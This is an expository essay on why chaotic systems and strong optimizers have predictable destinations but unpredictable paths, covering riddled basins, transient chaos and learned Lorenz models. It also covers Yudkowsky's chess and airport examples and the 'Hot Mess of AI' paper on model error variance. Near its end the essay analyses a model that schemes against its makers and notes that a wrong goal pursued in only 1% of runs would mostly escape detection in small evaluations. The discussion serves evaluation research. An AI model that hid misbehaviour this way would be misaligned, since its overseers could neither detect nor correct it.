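A forecaster who cannot tell which basin a system starts in can still give odds. If the starting state is random, each destination's probability is its basin's share of the volume. Daza and colleagues compare this to a loaded die. If the basin of one face has 20 times the volume of the others combined, that face comes up about 95% of the time. But volume does not show how much a measurement of the starting state would help. Two basins can each fill half the space, arranged either like the squares of a coarse chessboard or like the black and white dots of television static. Knowing the approximate start usually settles the outcome on the chessboard but not in the static. *Basin entropy* (2016) proposes a measure that distinguishes the two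 cases by dividing the state space into small boxes and averaging how mixed the outcomes are within each box.

Basin volumes are also easy to misjudge when a system has many variables. Yuanzhao Zhang and Steven Strogatz found that in a ring of coupled oscillators, more than 99% of a basin can lie outside the cube that one might draw around its attractor, in long thin "tentacles", according to the Santa Fe Institute's *When is a basin of attraction like an octopus?* (2021). Geometry is part of the reason. Widening a 100-dimensional cube by 10% multiplies its volume by nearly 14,000, so almost all the volume is far from the centre. An engineer who tests a power grid only with small disturbances around its normal state therefore learns little about the size of that state's basin.

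### Riddled basins

Sommerer's particle can also move in a second direction, y, across the line joining the two valleys. If the landscape is symmetric about that line, a particle that starts on the line with no sideways speed never leaves it and behaves as before. The Lyapunov exponent for sideways errors is −0.012. Because it is negative, a particle that starts slightly off the line drifts back to it on average and settles on one of the two strange attractors.

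That is only an average, though. Parts of each attractor push particles away from the line, and a particle that follows them for long enough escapes and may end up on the other attractor. Particles can escape this way however close to the line they start, so any ball, however small, around a start that leads to one attractor contains a positive share of starts that lead to the other. Such basins are called riddled. The two sets are attractors only in John Milnor's wider sense, which requires that a positive share of starting states end up there but not that everything nearby does.

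After James Alexander noticed two attractors of a simple map appearing to cross on a computer screen, he and three colleagues proved in 1992 that riddled basins exist. Many mathematicians and physicists suspected that the map's peculiar form was responsible, so Sommerer and Edward Ott looked for riddled basins in ordinary mechanics and found them in the particle system in 1993. In *Intermingled Basins for the Triangle Map* (1996), Alexander, Hunt and colleagues proved for a map with three attractors that any region containing a positive volume of one basin also contains positive volumes of the other two. They showed that this holds for a set of parameter values of positive size.

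The uncertainty exponent of the particle system is about 0.01, so Sommerer estimates that improving the measurement by ten orders of magnitude reduces the uncertain share by only about 25%. *Riddled Basins of Attraction in Systems Exhibiting Extreme Events* (2017) reports an exponent of about 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ for another system. There the same improvement would reduce the uncertain share by about 0.002%, which makes better instruments practically useless for forecasting the destination.

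Without noise, the forecaster still knows that the particle will settle on one of two attractors, and can estimate the odds by sampling many starts. With noise, small random kicks keep the particle from ever quite reaching the line, so it eventually hits an escape route and switches. It then stays in one valley or the other for long periods but never settles permanently in either.

Riddled basins are rarer than chaos because they need a surface that trajectories starting on it cannot leave, which usually comes from a symmetry. But engineers sometimes build the symmetry in. When two identical chaotic circuits are coupled, the states in which they move in step form such a surface, and a group at the US Naval Research Laboratory demonstrated riddled basins in a circuit of this kind. In what *Basins of Attraction* (2025) describes as local riddling, trajectories burst away from the attractor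 but eventually return to it, so they arrive late but their destination can still be predicted.

### Chaos that ends

The logistic map x → rx(1 − x) with r = 4 keeps x between 0 and 1 forever. If r is slightly larger, the map's maximum, at x = 1/2, rises above 1. A value of x very close to 1/2 then lands above 1, the next step makes x negative, and after that x decreases towards minus infinity. Until then, the orbit looks like the chaos at r = 4.

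The average wait is easy to work out. The next value exceeds 1 when x is within about √(r − 4)/4 of 1/2, an interval of width √(r − 4)/2. The frequencies at r = 4 give the density of visits at x = 1/2, which is 2/π. The chance of hitting the interval on any given step is therefore about √(r − 4)/π, and the average wait is

⟨τ⟩ ≈ π/√(r − 4)

*Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) gives the same inverse square-root law. For r = 4.0001, the average wait before escape is about 314 steps, and nearly three in four orbits show nothing unusual in their first 100 steps. The chance of escape is the same at each step, so an orbit that has behaved normally for a thousand steps will still take about 314 more, on average, to escape.

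This behaviour is transient chaos, and the sudden change at r = 4 is a boundary crisis, in which a chaotic attractor grows until it touches the edge of its own basin. *Anomalous oscillations of average transient lifetimes near crises* lists two other kinds. In an interior crisis, the system begins to burst briefly into a larger region and return. In an attractor-merging crisis, it begins to jump between formerly separate attractors. A forecaster whose observations all come from before the crisis would underestimate the size of the destination in these two cases, and in a boundary crisis would predict a destination that no longer exists.

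Crises also occur in fluids. *Emergence of spatio-temporal dynamics from exact coherent solutions in pipe flow* (2015) studies isolated chaotic spots in fluid flowing through a pipe. The spots persist up to a Reynolds number (a measure of the flow's speed relative to its viscosity) of about 1545, beyond which they eventually die out. The distance between the chaotic attractor and the edge of its basin shrinks to zero at the same value, as a boundary crisis requires. In *Preturbulence* (1979), Kaplan and Yorke describe a regime of the Lorenz system that comes before the onset of chaos. At ρ = 22, for example, a trajectory may wander over both wings for a long time and then spiral into steady turning in one direction.

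Someone who knows the rule behind a chaotic transient can still forecast the final destination, the odds of escape in any given period, and how often each state occurs while the chaos lasts. But an observer with only a record of the transient may not know that the chaos is temporary.

### Periodic windows

At r = 3.8282 the logistic map produces long, nearly regular stretches broken by irregular bursts, which *The discontinuous dynamics and non-autonomous chaos* (2008) gives as an example of intermittency. Just above r = 1 + √8, or about 3.8284, the bursts eventually stop and almost every orbit settles into a cycle of three values. At r = 3.83 these values are roughly 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957, and the orbit spends a third of its time near each. The cycle marks the start of a periodic window, which ends at about r = 3.857, according to *Backward asymptotics in S-unimodal maps* (2021). Before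 the window ends, the cycle gives way to more complicated attractors.

A forecaster who knows r only to three decimal places, as 3.828, cannot tell whether the long-run behaviour will be irregular or a cycle of three. The ranges of r that Wilkinson described as lying close to every chaotic value are windows like this one, though most are much narrower. *Transverse instability for non-normal parameters* calls chaos fragile when it has such windows close by. It also discusses a conjecture by Ernest Barreto and colleagues that many other chaotic attractors with one positive Lyapunov exponent are fragile. The Lorenz attractor is not fragile, since it provably survives small changes to its parameters.

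Within the logistic map's windows, the attracting cycle mostly shifts gradually as r changes. *Strange bifurcation diagrams* (2026) describes a family of maps in which a small parameter change can move the attracting cycle a long way at some parameter values.

The trapping region still holds for any r between 3.828 and 3.83, so x will stay between 0.15 and 0.96 whether or not it settles into a cycle. Random variation in r can also make long-run frequencies predictable again. *Noisy Fixed Points* (2024) proves that when r varies at random between 3.87 and 4, the logistic map has a single long-run distribution, and that other distributions of starting values converge to it. This range contains infinitely many periodic windows, but r never stays in one long enough for x to settle into a cycle.

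### Averages that never settle

In the 1970s Rufus Bowen described a non-chaotic flow in the plane, which he seems never to have published. It has two saddles, A and B, which are steady states that trajectories approach from some directions and leave in others. One trajectory runs from A to B and another from B back to A, forming a loop. Trajectories inside the loop spiral out towards it. The flow is very slow near a saddle, and a trajectory passes closer to both saddles each time round, so each stay lasts longer than the one before.

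Suppose each stay is twice as long as the last, so the system spends 1 hour near A, 2 near B, 4 near A, 8 near B and so on. After 15 hours it has spent 5 near A, a third of the total. After the next stay, of 16 hours, it has spent 21 of 31 hours near A, or about two thirds. The share keeps swinging between about a third and two thirds, and each swing takes twice as long as the one before, so the average never converges. *Higher Order Birkhoff Averages* (2008) works through this mechanism in detail.

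David Ruelle used the term historic behaviour for trajectories whose time averages never settle. The destination is still predictable here, because every trajectory inside the loop approaches the loop. The path is also fairly predictable, because a forecaster who has timed the last few stays near the saddle points can estimate the length of the next one. The only forecast that fails is that of the long-run averages, which can still be predicted in the Lorenz system after the path is lost.

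Bowen's flow depends on a coincidence, because the trajectory leaving each saddle has to arrive exactly at the other. *On Takens' Last Problem* (2016) notes that a small change that breaks this loop removes the effect, and uses the flow as a first step towards examples that need no such coincidence. It also cites Hofbauer and Keller's older result that, at some values of r, the logistic map has historic behaviour for almost every starting point. So a simple rule and a trapping region do not guarantee that long-run frequencies exist.

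### Frequencies that no program can compute

A forecaster who has no formula for a system's long-run frequencies usually simulates it for a long time and counts how often each outcome occurs. Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann developed this approach, the Monte Carlo method, for nuclear weapons research. *How to lose at Monte Carlo* (2019) presents logistic maps for which it cannot work. Almost every orbit of these maps has the same long-run frequencies, but no computer program can find them, even with unlimited time and access to as many digits of the parameter r as it needs. *Ulam meets Turing* (2025) constructs quadratic maps, the family to which the logistic map belongs, with the same property.

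A rough argument shows how this is possible. A program has read only finitely many digits of r when it prints an estimate of the frequencies. Those digits leave a small range of possible values, which can have quite different frequencies for the same reason that periodic windows lie close to chaotic values. We can then choose the remaining digits to make the estimate wrong. Repeating this for every possible program, while keeping the earlier programs wrong, produces a value of r for which no program estimates the frequencies correctly.

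The forecaster can still prove that x stays in the trapping region, and can compute the orbit from a known start for as many steps as the available computing power allows. But no amount of computation is enough to know when the observed frequencies have come close to the true ones. In the doubling map, the difficulty was only that a distant state took too much computation to reach.

*Ulam meets Turing* leaves open how common such systems are in families with more variables, and whether they are likely to arise in practice. The construction depends on a carefully chosen r, and a little randomness in the rule would probably blur the distinctions it relies on, as it does for periodic windows. The result therefore limits what a general method can guarantee, but it is weak evidence about any particular system.

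### Models that learn the wrong attractor

A more ordinary failure occurs when nobody knows the rule and a neural network has to learn it from data. In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) trained networks to reproduce the Lorenz equations from 10,000 points along a trajectory. Each network computes the rate of change at a given state, and a standard solver turns these rates into a path. A trained network's average error was below 5% on 8,000 test points, but over a long run its path traced the wrong figure and visited its parts with the wrong frequencies. Over 500 time units, the simplest network's average state was 15.2 units from the true average, more than half the distance between the centres of the Lorenz attractor's two wings.

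The same network got the largest Lyapunov exponent about right but the strongly negative one wrong. Its chaos on the attractor therefore looked normal, but its trajectories converged to the attractor at the wrong rate. A model can closely match the rates of change at the sampled points and still be wrong about how they vary between neighboring points, which determines the rate of convergence.

Park and colleagues then also trained the networks on the Jacobian, the matrix of how each output responds to a small change in each input. The simplest network's error in the average state fell from 15.2 to 0.65, and its combined error in the three Lyapunov exponents fell from 9.7 to 0.012. Two other network designs improved as well. Without the Jacobian training, one of them, a residual network, had an error of only 0.78 in its average state but 10.9 in its exponents, so a model can be accurate on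 one long-run measure and inaccurate on another.

Park and colleagues' theoretical explanation uses shadowing. If the model has only small errors in both values and slopes at each step, then in well-behaved chaotic systems some true trajectory stays close to the model's trajectory the whole time. The model's frequencies are then close to those of the true trajectory, but that trajectory might have atypical frequencies, like the orbit of 1/3 in the doubling map. They had to assume that it is typical, and they found a case where it apparently is not. For a variant of a tent-shaped map, networks trained on the slopes had small errors and still gave the wrong frequencies. Slopes also take a lot of computation to estimate in systems with many variables.

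Later work has tried to do without them. *Watch your neighbors* (2026) trains a model on how small neighbourhoods of states move and spread, which contains some of the same information. It compares this with DySLIM, which directly penalises a model for having the wrong long-run distribution. DySLIM matched long-run frequencies slightly better, while training on neighbourhoods reproduced the local stretching and squeezing much better.

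Researchers now also test models on more than their next-step predictions. *Physics is the Best Teacher* (2026) runs each model from 500 starting points for 50 Lyapunov times (one Lyapunov time is 1/λ, the time in which a small error grows by a factor of e). It discards the first five Lyapunov times of each run and compares the remaining 450,000 states with a set from an accurate solver. This test can show that a model visits states with the wrong frequencies, even long after its path has diverged from the true one.

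The result of testing a model's long-run behavior depends on where the runs start. *Learning the climate of dynamical systems with state-space systems* (2025) trained models on the Lorenz system and started them from a cloud of points on the right-hand wing of its attractor. Forecasts of individual points soon failed, but the cloud spread out to the correct distribution and stayed there. Some models also had an attractor that the Lorenz system lacks, either a repeating cycle or a resting point away from the two wings. In well-trained models, trajectories that began on the wings did not fall into this attractor, but those that began elsewhere could, so a test that starts every run on the true attractor would miss it.

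## Why a strong optimizer's outcome can be easier to forecast than its actions

An amateur's forecast of losing to a grandmaster depends on knowing that the grandmaster is trying to win and how good the grandmaster is at it. If both players moved at random, most games would end in a draw, whereas states of the Lorenz system move onto its attractor without anyone steering them there.

### Kasparov and the drive to the airport

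In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what he expects to see differently when he believes that Garry Kasparov is a better chess player than another grandmaster, whom he calls Mr. G. Yudkowsky plays too badly to predict Kasparov's moves. If he had to guess, he would pick the best move he could find himself, and he would do the same for Mr. G, so his guesses for the two players would be identical in every position.

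He answers that the belief is about the final position, which can be a win for Kasparov, a draw or a win for Mr. G, with a resignation counting as a loss. Thinking Kasparov is the better player means putting more probability on the positions that are wins for him. There are a huge number of these, so the forecast is vague, but a great many other final positions would prove it wrong.

In his other example, a friend is driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. At each junction he cannot tell whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on, but he is sure they will arrive. He would be just as sure if the friend's house were somewhere else and every turn were different.

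Yudkowsky found this remarkable because the usual ways of predicting also give the steps along the way, whether one runs a model forward or uses a formula that jumps to the answer. If a coin starts heads up and turns over every minute, a formula shows that it will be heads up after a hundred minutes without working through each turn, and the same formula gives the face at minute 37. The forecast about the friend doesn't predict which way he will turn at any junction, and it doesn't even require the starting point. It depends only on the friend wanting Yudkowsky to catch the flight, planning well enough and knowing the city.

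The novelist Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a being of greatly amplified intelligence, but the editor John Campbell rejected it on the ground that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives the general rule that a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one where perfect play is out of reach. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Vingean uncertainty is the resulting state of mind, in which one is less sure of a more capable agent's particular actions but more sure of the final outcome. This uncertainty disappears in a game as simple as noughts and crosses, where the forecaster already knows the best moves.

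A person could in principle predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program on paper, as a reader of the Arbital entry objected. The entry allows for this with the words "without machine aid". Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who checked one position a minute would need almost 70,000 years to reproduce three minutes of its search. The forecaster lacks only computing power, as with the distant binary digits of √2 in the doubling map. Deep Blue's own programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew that it chose them in order to win.

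### A player made of someone's guesses

Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make in every position. These probabilities can always be calibrated, even if the observer has no idea which move Deep Blue will choose. If the observer gives each of 20 legal moves 5%, then over many positions the moves given 5% will be played one time in 20. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks each move at random according to the observer's probabilities. The observer's move forecasts for the two machines are the same at every turn, but the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a fair chance against RandomBlue.

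Suppose an observer assigns a 2% probability at each turn to blunders that lose the game. Deep Blue almost never plays them, but RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random according to the observer's probabilities, plays at least one within 40 moves 55% of the time.

RandomBlue's blunders must be ones that the observer does not recognise. If the observer is certain that no strong player would make a particular move, that move has zero probability and RandomBlue never makes it. How badly RandomBlue plays therefore depends on how well the observer understands chess. If Kasparov wrote the odds for his own moves, a machine that picked moves at random using those odds would be a formidable opponent. If someone who had solved chess wrote them, all the probability would fall on correct moves and the machine would play perfectly.

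A surprising move also means something different depending on which machine plays it. When Deep Blue plays a move the observer thought unlikely, the best explanation is that its search found a strength the observer missed, so the observer's prospects have worsened. When RandomBlue plays the same move, it has randomly picked an unlikely option. The move is probably as poor as it looks, and the observer's prospects have improved. Surprise alone is not evidence of skill, since a beginner who moves at random is also hard to predict, and the result of that game is predictable too.

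A forecaster can hold the same odds for every single move and different odds for the whole game without contradiction. The drive to the airport, reduced to a street grid, shows why.

### Twenty corners

Suppose the airport is 10 blocks east and 10 blocks north of the friend's house. Every shortest route covers 10 blocks east and 10 blocks north in some order, so there are 20!/(10!·10!) = 184,756 of them. The friend picks one at random, and all of them lead to the airport.

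Another driver tosses a fair coin at each of the 20 corners and goes east on heads and north on tails. This driver reaches the airport only if exactly 10 tosses come up heads, which has probability 184,756/2²⁰, or about 17.6%. A passenger who does not know where the airport is gives both drivers even odds of going east or north at every corner. If the passenger also treats the corners as independent, they will give both drivers a 17.6% chance of arriving, which is correct for the coin-tossing driver but far too low for the friend.

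Unlike the coin's turns, the friend's depend on the map, but this dependence is small, and someone without the map can't see it at a single corner. Recording the coin driver's route takes 20 bits, one for each toss, while recording the friend's takes log₂ 184,756, or about 17.5. The friend's knowledge of where to go thus removes only 2.5 bits of uncertainty over the whole drive, an eighth of a bit per corner, but that is enough to raise the chance of reaching the destination from 18% to 100%. A passenger with a map would not be much better at guessing turns, because the next turn is certain only once the car has used up all its eastward or all its northward blocks. On average, that leaves fewer than two corners.

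In chess, the tree of possible continuations corresponds to the map, and the observer can work out only a little of it. Deep Blue's moves depend on parts of the tree that the observer has not explored, while RandomBlue's depend only on parts the observer has explored. If a reasoner had unlimited computing power, its probabilities for the moves would determine its probabilities for the result, because it could follow the moves through the whole tree.

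### Choosing the best of many options

There are two separate reasons why an optimizer's outcome can be easier to foresee than its actions. One is selection. Suppose an optimizer has n options, each with a value drawn at random from between 0 and 1, and takes the best. The chance that a single option falls below some level x is x, so the chance that all n of them do is xⁿ. Setting xⁿ = 0.05 gives the level that the best option exceeds with 95% probability:

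x = 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 10 this is 0.741, and for n = 1000 it is 0.997. To an outsider who cannot see the values, each option is equally likely to be the one the optimizer took, so the uncertainty about its choice is log₂ n bits, or 3.3 bits for 10 options and 10 bits for 1000. Adding options therefore makes the result easier to predict even as the choice becomes harder to guess. Evolution by natural selection is somewhat similar, and Yudkowsky mentions it as a case in which nobody can predict the exact form of the next organism.

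The result depends on no option being worth more than 1. With many options, the best one is close to that limit, so the outcome has little room to vary. If the values instead follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, which has no upper limit, the best of 10 averages 2.9 and the best of 1000 averages 7.5, but the typical spread around the average stays near 1.3. More options then make a forecaster surer that the outcome will be good, but no surer how good it will be. With distributions that produce extreme values more often, the spread grows with the number of options. Chess suits forecasting the outcome very well in this respect, because no result is better than a win.

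### Correcting only what matters

The other reason is feedback. In a comment beneath *Belief in Intelligence*, a reader named Richard said there was nothing strange about the drive or the chess game. If you set a room's thermostat to 20 °C, he pointed out, you can predict the temperature indefinitely. You cannot predict when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. At best you can say that it will run more at night than by day. The thermostat keeps the temperature steady by turning the heating on and off as those conditions change.

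For example, a thermostat might keep a room at 20 °C with a 3,000-watt heater, where the room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. When it is 5 °C outside, the room loses 1,500 watts and the heater runs half the time. At −5 °C, the heater runs five-sixths of the time. Variation in the weather now shows up in the heater's schedule instead of the room's temperature. Without measuring the weather, the thermostat makes the outcome predictable by making its own actions depend on something the forecaster cannot predict.

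Richard added that one can detect a control system inside a sealed box by noticing that the result stays the same while the actions vary. He thought Kasparov differed from a thermostat only in that people know how a thermostat works. Another reader replied that this was Yudkowsky's own point. Richard and Yudkowsky do agree on nearly everything except how impressive this predictability is, but the thermostat, unlike the chess example, makes clear that the forecast doesn't require an intelligent agent with a plan. A third commenter objected that a pinball also ends up in the hole whatever route it takes, which bears on the comparison with attractors.

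Plans without feedback are fairly fragile. Suppose one driver on the grid follows a written list of 20 turns, takes the wrong street at 1% of corners, and keeps following the list anyway. This driver reaches the airport about 83% of the time. A driver who makes the same mistakes but then checks the map always arrives eventually. Most of the mistakes need no repair. A driver who goes east where the plan said north can go north later, as long as there were still eastward blocks to cover. The driver has to backtrack only after going past the tenth block east or north.

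This gives a good controller a reason to leave harmless deviations alone, which makes the details of its behaviour less predictable. Suppose you press on a kitchen scale with two fingers, aiming for a total of 10 newtons, and each finger's force drifts randomly by about 0.1 newtons between corrections. A controller that corrects only the total splits each correction equally between the fingers. Just before each correction, the total is off by about 0.14 newtons, and this error does not grow over time. But the controller never corrects how the load is divided between the fingers, so after 100 corrections each finger's force is typically about 0.7 newtons from where it began.

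A stricter controller could return each finger to 5 newtons every time, but it would make larger corrections. If every correction adds a random error in proportion to its size, as muscle commands roughly do, the errors the controller adds to the total have twice the variance, so the total is less accurate. Movement scientists call the set of combinations that give the right result the uncontrolled manifold, which here is the set of pairs of forces that add up to 10 newtons. Similarly, someone who reaches for the same cup repeatedly bends the shoulder and elbow a little differently each time, but the hand still reaches the cup.

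### Chess ratings and chess moves

Chess has a numerical system for forecasting results from skill. Each player has an Elo rating, which rises after better results than expected and falls after worse ones. *Skill and Prediction and Cheating at Chess*, a set of lecture slides from the University at Buffalo, explains that only differences between ratings matter, and that the old formula had a player 200 points above the opposition scoring 75%. The modern version uses a logistic curve. For a rating advantage of D points, the expected score is

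E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. An advantage of 200 points gives 0.76, 400 points gives 0.91, and 800 points gives 0.99. The formula contains nothing about openings, positions or style. Yudkowsky's Mr. G and Kasparov would draw identical guesses from a novice in every position, and two numbers from a rating list are enough to tell them apart.

However, this is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's explanation than it looks. Ratings summarise past results, and the system keeps adjusting them until the expected scores are about right, so a forecaster could use them without knowing that chess players want to win. Ratings do show that skill in chess is stable enough to forecast results from, and that the forecast becomes nearly certain over a rating gap far smaller than the one between an amateur and a champion.

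Forecasting the moves is harder but not hopeless. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at Buffalo, models how players choose moves in order to catch cheats. As Regan (2024) explains in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, the model treats the values that strong chess programs assign to the possible moves as the moves' utilities to the player. *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine*, another talk on the same model, describes its main equation, which estimates the probability of each move from the player's rating and the move's value compared with the other moves. Regan needs probabilities because someone who plays the computer's top move may just be a good player. Matching the computer is weak evidence of cheating when one move stands out, since an honest player would find that move too, but much stronger evidence when many moves are nearly equal.

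The same principle explains which moves an ordinary spectator can foresee. If one player captures a queen and the other can recapture, a beginner will predict the recapture, whoever is playing. Moves are hard to guess in positions with several good continuations, where the choice often matters little to the result, like the order of the turns on the grid. Even so, a forecaster with a 50% chance of guessing each of a champion's moves would foresee all 40 moves of a game only about once in a trillion attempts.

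Regan's approach also shows that Vingean uncertainty depends on the forecaster as well as the agent. He has programs that play better than any human. For someone with such a program, a stronger human player is easier to predict move by move, because that player is more likely to choose the moves the program rates highest. The moves get harder to predict as the player improves only if the forecaster is weaker than the player.

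### What the forecast needs

Yudkowsky's passenger needed to know that the friend wanted to get him to the airport. If the passenger thinks there is a 5% chance that the friend is secretly driving to a surprise party instead, the chance of reaching the airport is at most about 95%, however good the driver is. Skill makes the friend more likely to reach the intended destination, but it gives the passenger no information about what that destination is. A forecaster who doesn't know the goal can sometimes still predict a good deal about the means, because many goals call for the same means. For example, an engineer who found an alien machine with superconducting cables could infer that it moved electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for.

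The optimizer must also be competent enough to overcome whatever stands in its way. Kasparov's wins against amateurs were predictable because he was much stronger than they were. Against an opponent with the same rating, the Elo formula gives him an expected score of 0.5, even though both players know exactly what they want and are extremely good at getting it.

The target also has to be achievable. On a −15 °C night, the thermostat's heater runs constantly and the room still cools to 15 °C. The passenger whose flight leaves in five minutes will miss it even with the best driver in the city. If perfect play by both sides in chess leads to a draw, as most experts believe, no amount of skill can force a win against a perfect defender. A chaotic environment can similarly make some targets unachievable.

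These forecasts concern the optimizer's own criterion, but the forecaster may care about something else. If each of the n options also has a second value, random between 0 and 1 and unrelated to the first, the optimizer still picks the option with the highest first value. The second value of its choice is then a random number between 0 and 1, so the chance that it exceeds 0.9 is 10% whether there are 10 options or a million. For a forecaster who cares about the second value, more optimization power does not make the outcome better, worse or easier to predict.

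Suppose the passenger on the grid wants to stop at a café five blocks east and five blocks north of the start. Of the 184,756 shortest routes to the airport, 63,504 pass the café, so if the driver is equally likely to take any shortest route, the chance of passing it is 34%. The passenger can still be certain of reaching the airport, and a more skilful driver would change neither probability.

When the optimizer's criterion and the forecaster's agree only partly, the forecaster can predict the direction of the effect but not much about its size. Suppose scores on both criteria follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The best of 1000 options by the optimizer's criterion scores about 3.2 on that criterion and 1.6, on average, on the forecaster's. Its score on the forecaster's criterion is above average 97% of the time, but the standard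 deviation of that score is 0.88, hardly smaller than the 1 for an option picked at random. With a correlation of −0.5, the forecaster can be equally confident of a below-average result. These forecasts assume that a correlation found among ordinary options still holds among the extreme ones that a strong optimizer picks, which is often doubtful.

### Systematic and erratic errors in AI models

The argument so far assumes that the optimizer reliably pursues one criterion. Whether present AI systems do so is an empirical question. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines it by looking at the systems' mistakes. If a model fails because it consistently pursues the wrong goal, its mistakes should be similar from run to run, whereas they should vary if it fails because it pursues no goal consistently.

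Hägele and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, ran each model on the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance measures how much individual results scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 when every run goes wrong in the same way and 1 when the errors have no common direction.

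They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science and general-knowledge questions, questions about safety-related attitudes, and repairs to real software. In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions prompt longer reasoning, so they also compared runs on the same question. Runs with more reasoning than the median for that question were much more incoherent than the shorter ones, but about equally accurate.

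The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate the steps of an optimizer minimizing a simple valley-shaped function. Bigger networks did better, but increasing their size reduced bias much faster than variance. They seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

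Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance builds up over a long series of steps unless something corrects it, an explanation that fits the driver with the written list. When they averaged several answers by o4-mini to the same question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and bias stayed the same. They note that a system acting in the world often can't use this remedy, because it usually can't undo a step and try again. They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

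The measure drew much of the criticism. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a writer who posts as RobertM complained that "incoherence" suggests an inability to pursue goals, although the number is only a ratio. By this definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be extremely incoherent even though it would hardly ever go wrong, and a broken model that always printed the same answer would be perfectly coherent.

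The arithmetic of the software tasks supports his point. Each test of the repaired program scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If a model fails a given test in a share w of its runs, the total error is w, the squared bias is w² and the variance is w(1 − w). The error-incoherence, which is the variance divided by the total error, is therefore 1 − w, and it approaches 1 as failures become rare. Likewise, a champion who loses one game in a hundred has an error-incoherence of 0.99 but is still a safe bet. A high value is therefore compatible with a highly predictable outcome, because it measures how irregular the failures are, not how often they occur.

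RobertM also disputed the finding about size, citing results for another model family, Gemma 3, in which incoherence fell with size on four out of five groups of questions. The co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post that accompanied the paper, parts of which he called sloppy, but replied that two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison show incoherence rising with intelligence, and that the link with task length is extremely robust. One of those two settings is the exercise with the imitated optimizer, and the other is a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations, famous humans and AI models by how intelligent and how coherent they seemed. The third uses actual language models, and there the trend depends on how hard the questions are, so the evidence that language models' failures become less consistent as the models get larger is thin.

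The finding about length is more robust, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one. In that case the scatter would come from the questions and would be weak evidence about the models. Comparing runs on the same question does not rule this out. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects instead that the single number combines failures with different causes and remedies.

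The most important disagreement for forecasting is about what rare errors mean. Sohl-Dickstein said he would feel much safer with RobertM's hypothetical model, which has high variance and tiny bias, because any wrong goal it pursued would change from run to run. He also said that a model scheming against its makers would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome they did not want. That is true of a model that schemes every time. But if a model pursued the same wrong goal in 1% of its runs and did as it was told in the rest, its error would be almost entirely variance. Someone observing 30 runs of one task would have a 74% chance of seeing no failures.

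The tasks also had clear right answers, and the models all date from the first half of 2025. Hägele and colleagues say that their results do not cover a badly chosen training objective. As models become more capable, they expect both the scatter and the deviation from what the model was trained to do to shrink towards zero. If the objective was wrong, the remaining error is the gap between that objective and what its designers intended. Such a model would resemble the optimizer that chooses among a thousand options by someone else's criterion. Anyone who knew what the training had rewarded could easily foresee its results, even though its choices would be hard to guess.

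## Where the comparison between attractors and optimizers holds and where it breaks

It is easy to predict that a Lorenz trajectory will end up on the attractor's two wings and that a grandmaster will win, but hard to predict the steps that lead there. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) gives a reason to think this similarity is more than verbal. It defines optimization without mentioning minds, goals or choices, and its definition is nearly the same as the usual one for an attractor.

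### A basin and a target

Flint calls something an optimizing system if it tends to move from any state in a broad basin of attraction towards a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when disturbed on the way. The system includes everything involved, so the definition doesn't require separating the optimizer from the object being optimized. For example, if you seal a building crew in a chamber with food, power, bricks and a blueprint, the chamber will eventually contain a house, and if you remove a wall overnight, the crew will put it back in the morning. If you scramble the contents so thoroughly that there is no crew left, the chamber is in a state outside the basin.

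His simplest example is a short program that finds √2. It stores an estimate x and at each step replaces it with

x − 0.004·x·(x² − 2)

which moves x a little way downhill on the curve (x² − 2)². Flint points out that someone can overwrite x while the program runs and it will still end at √2, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer.

He takes the basin to be every number the computer can store, but it is smaller than that. Any start between 0 and about 15.9 leads to √2, but a start at −1 leads to −√2. At exactly 0 the program stops because the slope there is zero. Beyond about 22.4 in either direction, each step overshoots by more than the last and the numbers grow without limit. His comparison still holds, because the program has two attractors with a boundary between their basins, like the marble on a surface with two hollows.

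Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, similarly interprets the goals of living things as attractors far from equilibrium, meaning states that last only while energy keeps flowing through the system. He argues that this explains the usual signs of goal-directed behaviour, such as reaching the same end from different starts and compensating for disturbances. The compensation works only while the system stays in the same basin. His account needs no conscious intention and no cause that acts backwards from the future.

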